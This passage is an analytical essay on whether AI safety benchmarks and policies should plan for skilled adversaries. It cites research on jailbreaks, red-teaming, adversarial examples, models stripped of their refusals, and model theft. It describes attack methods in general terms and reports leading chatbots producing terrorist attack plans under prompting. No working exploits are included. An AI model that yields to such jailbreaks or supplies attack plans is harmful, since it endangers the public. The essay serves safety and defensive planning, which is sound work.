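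Some of the cases have outside support. Microsoft published its own account of the method the Russian hackers used against hotel guests, and a 2023 investigation by journalists had already described a surveillance product very similar to one that Anthropic found under development. OpenAI also reported a distillation campaign, which makes Anthropic's report of one more plausible but does not confirm who was responsible. The estimates of uplift have no comparable support, because they depend on what each actor could have done without Claude.

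## The reasons for leaving skilled attacks out, tested

People give seven main reasons for leaving skilled adversaries out of a harm taxonomy, a benchmark or a safety policy. Some of these reasons justify narrowing a single document, but most don't support the much stronger claim that nobody needs to plan for skilled adversaries at all.

| Reason | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequency** | Simple misuse causes most of the harm, and a document should cover whatever causes most harm | The document can leave skilled attackers out |
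| **Uplift** | Skilled actors gain little from a model or would succeed without it, and safeguards matter only where a model adds danger | Safeguards need not stop skilled actors |
| **Adaptation** | Skilled adversaries respond to each defence, and a fixed test cannot | A fixed test should not try to represent them |
| **Division of labour** | Attacks on computer systems are a job for security teams, and AI companies have such teams | Safety documents can leave attacks to them |
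| **Secrecy** | Listing types of attack helps attackers more than defenders | Documents should not list them |
| **Cost** | Only very expensive protection would stop a state, and the money would do more good elsewhere | Developers should not try to stop states |
| **Responsibility** | People who deliberately cause harm are responsible for it, and developers need to plan only for harm that is their own responsibility | Developers need not plan for attackers |

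### Most harm comes from simple misuse

The incident counts support this argument only weakly, because they come mostly from news reports that miss skilled attacks. Even perfect counts would not settle it, since they measure how often harm happens and not how bad it is. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a paper on how conflicts other than great-power wars could add to AI risk, divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the attempt rate, the success rate and the severity. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

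*Expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm from each success*

Suppose 10,000 novices and five experts each make one attempt to cause harm with the help of an AI system. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Attempts | Chance of success | Harm from each success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Novices** | 10,000 | 0.1% | 1 unit | 10 units |
| **Experts** | 5 | 50% | 1,000 units | 2,500 units |

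On average, ten novices and 2.5 experts would succeed. A complete incident database would record four successful novices for every successful expert, although the experts would cause 250 times as much harm in total. The two groups would cause equal harm if each expert's success caused only 4 units. If the experts' chance of success were 1% instead of 50%, that figure would be 200 units.

Policy writers also need to know how much of the harm a policy could prevent. In this example, a safeguard that stopped half the successful novices would prevent 5 units of harm, while one that lowered the experts' chance of success from 50% to 49% would prevent 50. But a safeguard that every expert could get past would prevent none of the experts' 2,500 units, so a large expected harm doesn't by itself justify spending money on a safeguard.

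An obvious objection is that the 1,000 units are a guess about events that have hardly ever happened. The best recent attempt to think through such an event is *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out what caused it. This one examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

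Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the study, explained it in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* In the study, an attack is major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds resemble those in some laws on advanced AI. Casper expects that such an attack would probably involve either a closed model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model.

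This is a forecast and cannot show how likely an attack is. It gives a reason to consider severe harm separately from common harm, but it also complicates the case for covering skilled attacks on AI systems, because neither of Casper's two routes requires such an attack. Someone who knows a lot about explosives could ask a badly protected model plain questions, and would belong in the bottom left cell of the grid with the professional criminal.

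Recent tests suggest this concern is realistic. According to Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office reported in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. Juelich, who also worked on the Belfer study, interviewed former Boko Haram members, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed a test by Tech Against Terrorism.

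Terrorists have also rarely chosen elaborate methods. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article in the West Point counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, argues that they have generally preferred technology that is cheap, accessible and reliable. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that they will exploit AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with "cumulative rather than revolutionary" results.

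The frequency argument therefore has some force when applied to methods. A benchmark might reasonably start with plain requests and well-known jailbreaks, since even a very destructive group may need nothing more. It is a much weaker reason to test only for minor harms or to assume that every user is ignorant. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, describes dangerous AI capabilities as a low-probability but high-impact risk, and counting incidents will underrate risks of that kind.

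Such risks can be estimated without waiting for a disaster. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The prices would be rough but would at least include severity, which a count leaves out.

### The debate on realistic attackers

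Computer scientists argued about a similar question before chatbots became popular. Many studied adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. The usual example was a picture with changes too small for a person to notice. Critics said that real attackers didn't work this way, and people sometimes cite those critics as a reason to ignore sophisticated attacks.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues examined the assumptions behind dozens of papers on defences. In nearly all of them, the attacker received a randomly chosen input and could change it only by a small, mathematically limited amount. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, but found no compelling example.

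Their best-known example is a stop sign. Researchers had worried that someone might subtly alter a sign so that self-driving cars would misread it. This takes considerable effort and expertise and may not work on a particular car. Knocking the sign over is much easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and always hides the sign from the model. Carmakers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because signs also blow down in the wind.

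Gilmer and colleagues mainly objected that the usual assumptions restricted the attacker too much. They were not asking researchers to assume a weaker attacker. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can make large, obvious changes to the picture because viewers want to see the match and will tolerate them. A malware author can rewrite almost anything as long as the program still works. A defence that resists only tiny changes could fail against both.

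*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which drew on evaluations of systems already in use, concluded that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than sophisticated ones and "just as hard to defend against".

The debate takes its slogan from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), which first circulated in 2022. A gradient measures how a model's output responds to small changes in its input, and an attacker can use it to calculate how to improve an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident involving gradients. They also reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 88 concerned attacks on machine learning, but only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's own labour.

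They qualified their slogan, ending their conference presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)." Incident reports may also omit the attacker's technique, so the database could not settle the question.

Their evidence also includes skilled attackers who used no gradients. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winners needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team needed 608, and both relied entirely on their knowledge of the field. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, and the winners were the last. Counting only attempts understated the effort behind the winning attack because it left out the team's time and expertise.

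Later evidence from Microsoft supports the slogan and helps to explain it. By October 2024 the company's red team had tested more than 100 AI products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Handwritten jailbreaks also spread much more widely on web forums than computer-optimised ones. Even so, the red team's work could be quite skilled. In one operation, it combined several handmade attacks to get private user data out of an application. No step required advanced mathematics, but the team had to understand how the whole application worked.

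Bullwinkel and colleagues think real adversaries avoid expensive attacks because most models are cheap to jailbreak. If so, adversaries could move away from simple methods as defences improve. By July 2026, Timm and colleagues could find universal jailbreaks for some leading models for a few hundred dollars or less, but they found none for others. Attackers who want to use the better-defended models may therefore already need better methods.

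Whether an attack is realistic also depends on the attacker's access to the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that detect network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues to argue that gradient attacks are impractical. This is plausible for those systems, since outsiders cannot see inside the model or freely send it inputs. The argument applies poorly to open-weight language models, because anyone who downloads one can compute its gradients.

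The debate gives researchers good reason to spend less time on one academic method. It does not justify leaving out skilled people.

### Skilled actors gain little, or would succeed anyway

A virologist may learn nothing new from a chatbot, and a government laboratory may build a weapon with or without one. Both are claims about uplift, so a developer can test them for a particular model and kind of expert, and reasonably give such experts lower priority if the claims hold. But the answer changes as models improve. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a risk that AI will help non-experts make existing weapons and help experts make new ones. Anthropic no longer assures people that its current models could not help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology.

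The second problem is that experts can pass their methods on to novices, even if they gain nothing for themselves. An expert who finds a way past a model's safeguards can put the method into a forum post, a program or a modified model. A novice can then use it without understanding why it works. The novice with the pasted jailbreak depends on an expert they may never have met.

Some of these tools were built for legitimate testing. Microsoft's PyRIT, a free, open-source program, helps testers run many attacks automatically and score the results. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it can also jailbreak a target model automatically, and compare it to a broom, which can sweep a floor or hit someone over the head. They released it so that other organisations could find weaknesses in their own systems, but nobody can limit its use to those organisations.

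Modified models require even less of the user. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly trained to lack safeguards. A novice who downloads one doesn't need a jailbreak, because somebody else has already removed the refusals. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* found almost no guardrails in open-weight models modified this way.

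In the earlier example, suppose an expert publishes a tool that raises each novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. The expected harm from the 10,000 novices rises from 10 units to 30. The extra 20 units would not have occurred without the expert's tool, but every incident report would describe an unskilled user. A document that excluded expert techniques on the grounds that experts gain little from AI would miss this harm.

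Defenders of the uplift argument can reply that a tool is only as dangerous as the model it unlocks. *Guardrails Under Test* also treats a model's capability as the upper limit of the threat. A weak model with no safeguards may add little to what a search engine provides, and the company that hosts a stronger model can block a published jailbreak. But models keep getting more capable. In late 2025 Casper described open-weight models as only "a few months behind" closed ones, and no company can fix a copy already downloaded.

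### Attacks adapt, so a fixed test cannot represent them

This is the most convincing of the seven reasons, if it is limited to fixed tests. Gilmer and colleagues explain that the defender's task depends on who moves first. If the attacker moves first and does not change tactics, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train a model to resist it. If the defender moves first, the model has to withstand anything the attacker might think of after studying it. In a test with a fixed list of prompts, the attacker always moves first, so the test does not represent a skilled adversary who waits to see the defence.

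Researchers have often confused the two situations. Gilmer and colleagues refer to 18 proposed defences that later work found weaker than their inventors had reported. They also describe a warning sign called hardness inversion, in which a system seems to resist a stronger attacker better than a weaker one. This should not happen, because a stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one. It usually means the testers did not make good use of the stronger attacker's abilities.

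The same reasoning applies to the negative resilience gaps in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, where some models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. An attacker who found that jailbreaks made a model safer would use plain requests instead. A negative gap can therefore describe how a model responds to a particular set of jailbreaks, but it cannot mean that people who know about jailbreaks are less dangerous than people who don't.

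A fixed test is still useful if its designers are clear about its limits. The terrorism benchmark described in *Guardrails Under Test* gave 27 models single, plain prompts without jailbreaks, and its designers call every figure a lower bound. A high figure is very informative because it means that users need no expertise to get help with terrorism from the model. A low figure is much less informative because it shows only that they would have to try harder.

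The objection to this reason is that if a fixed test cannot represent an expert, designers have a reason to use another kind of test. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe one, red-teaming, which they stress is different from benchmarking. A benchmark makes it easy to compare models on the same data, but it measures kinds of harm that its designers already knew about. A red team takes much more human effort but can look for new kinds. For example, Microsoft's team built an automated telephone scammer from a jailbroken model and ordinary speech software to find out how a persuasive model might be misused.

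Red-teaming cannot prove that a model is secure either. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. They therefore recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which make the next attack harder but do not rule it out. A developer that does this can estimate how much work it takes to defeat a model, as the AI Security Leaderboard does, instead of only reporting whether the model passed.

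### Security teams already cover them

Much of this is true. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of machine learning practitioners, conventional threats such as poor access control and stolen computing resources still seemed to be a bigger concern than attacks on models. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that an attack on a model is usually a middle step in a longer operation. If an outsider can reach a model's inner workings, the real problem may be a weak password or a lack of monitoring, which would be a security team's job to fix.

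In one of Microsoft's operations, for example, the red team found that an AI service for processing videos used an outdated software component, through which an attacker might have reached internal resources. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network, a repair that didn't involve the AI model.

A stronger password or a better firewall would not help against a jailbreak, because the attacker has a valid account and enters text where users are meant to. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), people who don't distinguish model security from general IT security can overestimate how well established defences will work. It adds that awareness of the subject among practitioners is generally quite low, so the presence of a security team is weak evidence that anyone at a company is working on jailbreaks.

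The word "red-teaming" can hide the problem because safety and security teams both use it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) found significant uncertainty about what AI red-teaming means and how it relates to the cybersecurity practice of the same name. Feffer and Sinha thought red-teaming could be valuable but warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". A company could truthfully say it had red-teamed a model after checking only for offensive answers, or only for leaked passwords.

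Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, raise the same difficulty. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend them as a way for companies and academics to work together. They suit conventional vulnerabilities, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe as usually reproducible, explainable and easy to grade for severity. When a chatbot gives a harmful response, however, the same prompt may work only some of the time, nobody may know why it worked, and people may disagree about how harmful the answer was. A security team therefore has practical reasons to keep jailbreaks out of its bounty, even if it considers them important.

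Anthropic's payments for universal jailbreaks avoid some of these problems. A universal jailbreak is easier to confirm than a single bad answer, and more clearly worth paying for. But these payments don't cover weaker jailbreaks, including many that a novice might copy. Someone else at the company has to accept reports of those, or people will post them on a web forum instead.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe one way to narrow the gap. Microsoft's red team handles both safety and security, and it describes every case by the system, the person using it, the methods, the weakness and the impact. The same terms cover a scammer who jailbreaks a chatbot, a distressed user who receives a dangerous answer by accident, and a hacker who exploits old software. The red team still relies on product teams to make repairs and on partner teams to run safety benchmarks.

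A safety document can therefore reasonably leave attacks to a security team if that team has agreed to cover them. Companies can easily assume such an agreement exists when it doesn't. RAND's work on theft and the first MLCommons safety benchmark both left out jailbreaks, so a company that relied only on those two would have no plan for a customer who used one.

### Publishing attack categories helps attackers

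This argument is weak because it treats a category as if it were a set of instructions. Reading that "prompt injection" exists teaches someone very little about how to carry it out against a particular product. MLCommons publishes its categories without the attacks themselves, which shows that a document can cover skilled techniques without teaching them.

The argument is stronger for detailed results, because even a table of which attack worked best on which model would save an attacker time and money. This is a reason to publish averages or delay publication, and designers can do either and still include skilled attackers in the test.

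Secrecy also harms defenders. Apruzzese and colleagues found that only half of the papers they reviewed had publicly available source code. They recommend releasing it so that others can find and correct mistakes, which are common in such a fast-moving field. If the inventors of the 18 weak defences had kept their methods secret, companies might have relied on those defences for much longer.

Disclosing an attack helps defenders most when they can fix the weakness it exploits. The company that runs a hosted model can fix it for all users, after which the attack loses most of its value. The developer of an open-weight model can release a better version, but the old copies stay vulnerable and anyone can keep using them. Although open-weight models are the easiest for independent researchers to test, evaluators have more reason to be cautious about disclosing attacks on them, so it would be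 a mistake to use the same disclosure rule for both kinds of model.

### Stopping states costs too much

Security specialists accept most of this argument. Apruzzese and colleagues start from the principle that any attack will succeed given enough resources, so a defence can only "raise the bar". For Bullwinkel and colleagues, the aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. In simple terms, an attack is worth attempting if:

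*Chance of success × value of success > cost of the attack*

Suppose a stolen model would be worth $10 million to a criminal group, and the group has a 20% chance of stealing it. The expected value of an attempt is $2 million, so an attempt that costs $1 million is worthwhile. The developer can deter the group without making theft impossible, either by raising the cost above $2 million or by cutting the chance of success below 10%.

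A determined state may value the same model at billions of dollars, or want it for non-financial reasons. A developer that cannot stop such an attacker is right to say so, because promising otherwise would mislead customers and regulators. Anthropic did this when it excluded targeted state operations from ASL-3.

But not all skilled adversaries are states. RAND's five classes include professional criminals and organised syndicates whose budgets are a tiny fraction of a leading state's. An argument about the cost of stopping the strongest class does not apply to the others. Weaker protection can also be worthwhile. Apruzzese and colleagues argue this for defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

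Malware detection is a good precedent for this kind of modest defence. Gilmer and colleagues note that companies often use statistical detectors while assuming a motivated attacker can fool them. The detectors still catch known malware from unsophisticated attackers and help analysts sort the rest. They become a problem only if somebody treats them as complete protection.

A developer pays for its own security, but other people would suffer most of the harm from a stolen model or a terrorist attack, so protection that is too expensive for the company could still be worth the money to the public. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies have more at stake than they may realise, because a major AI-enabled attack could lead to heavy-handed regulation of the whole industry. It urges them to treat attacks with conventional weapons as seriously as chemical, biological,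 radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire experts in terrorism. These steps would cost far less than defending a data centre against a foreign intelligence service.

The cost argument therefore supports limiting what a developer promises to stop. The developer should still include state attackers in its risk assessment, because if it cannot protect a model from them, it may need to consider whether to build or release the model. The AI Safety Institute's draft guidance gives much the same advice for models whose theft would be too dangerous.

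### Responsibility lies with the attacker

Hardly anyone disputes that a person who uses AI to plan a bombing is responsible for it. But one person's blame need not reduce anyone else's, so the argument is wrong to assume that this leaves no responsibility for others. A bank robber is to blame for a robbery, but customers would still be angry to learn that the bank had left its vault open.

The argument also excludes too much. A novice who plainly asks for a phishing email acts as deliberately as an expert who defeats a filter to get one. If a user's deliberate wrongdoing relieved the developer of all responsibility, developers would have no reason to train models to refuse harmful requests, and even the simplest misuse would be out of scope, which no designer of a safety benchmark can accept.

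A better version of the argument rests on what a developer could have foreseen and prevented. A developer can easily predict a plain request but might not predict an attack that an expert invented last week. It is fair to blame the developer less for such an attack, and Qi and colleagues suggest that a court might agree. This defence gets weaker once an attack is public. It also doesn't justify failing to look for such attacks in advance, since what a developer could have foreseen depends partly on how hard it looked.

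Bullwinkel and colleagues offer a different reason to worry less about attackers. They think the same harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user receives it than when an adversary does, and they criticise AI safety research for neglecting such accidents. They have a good point about offensive or upsetting content, which mostly harms the person who reads it. Information about weapons is probably worse when an adversary receives it, because an innocent user has no plans to use it.

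The Belfer Center study takes the opposite approach from the responsibility argument. It considers terrorist attacks, where the attacker is clearly guilty, and still examines which choices by developers, distributors and governments might make an attack possible. Distributors are easy to overlook, but a website that hosts a model without safeguards can decide whether to keep offering the download, even if it neither trained the model nor removed its refusals. Laws that punish terrorists are necessary and may deter some of them, but they do little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack. The people who build and distribute AI systems therefore have to make some of the decisions that could prevent such an attack.
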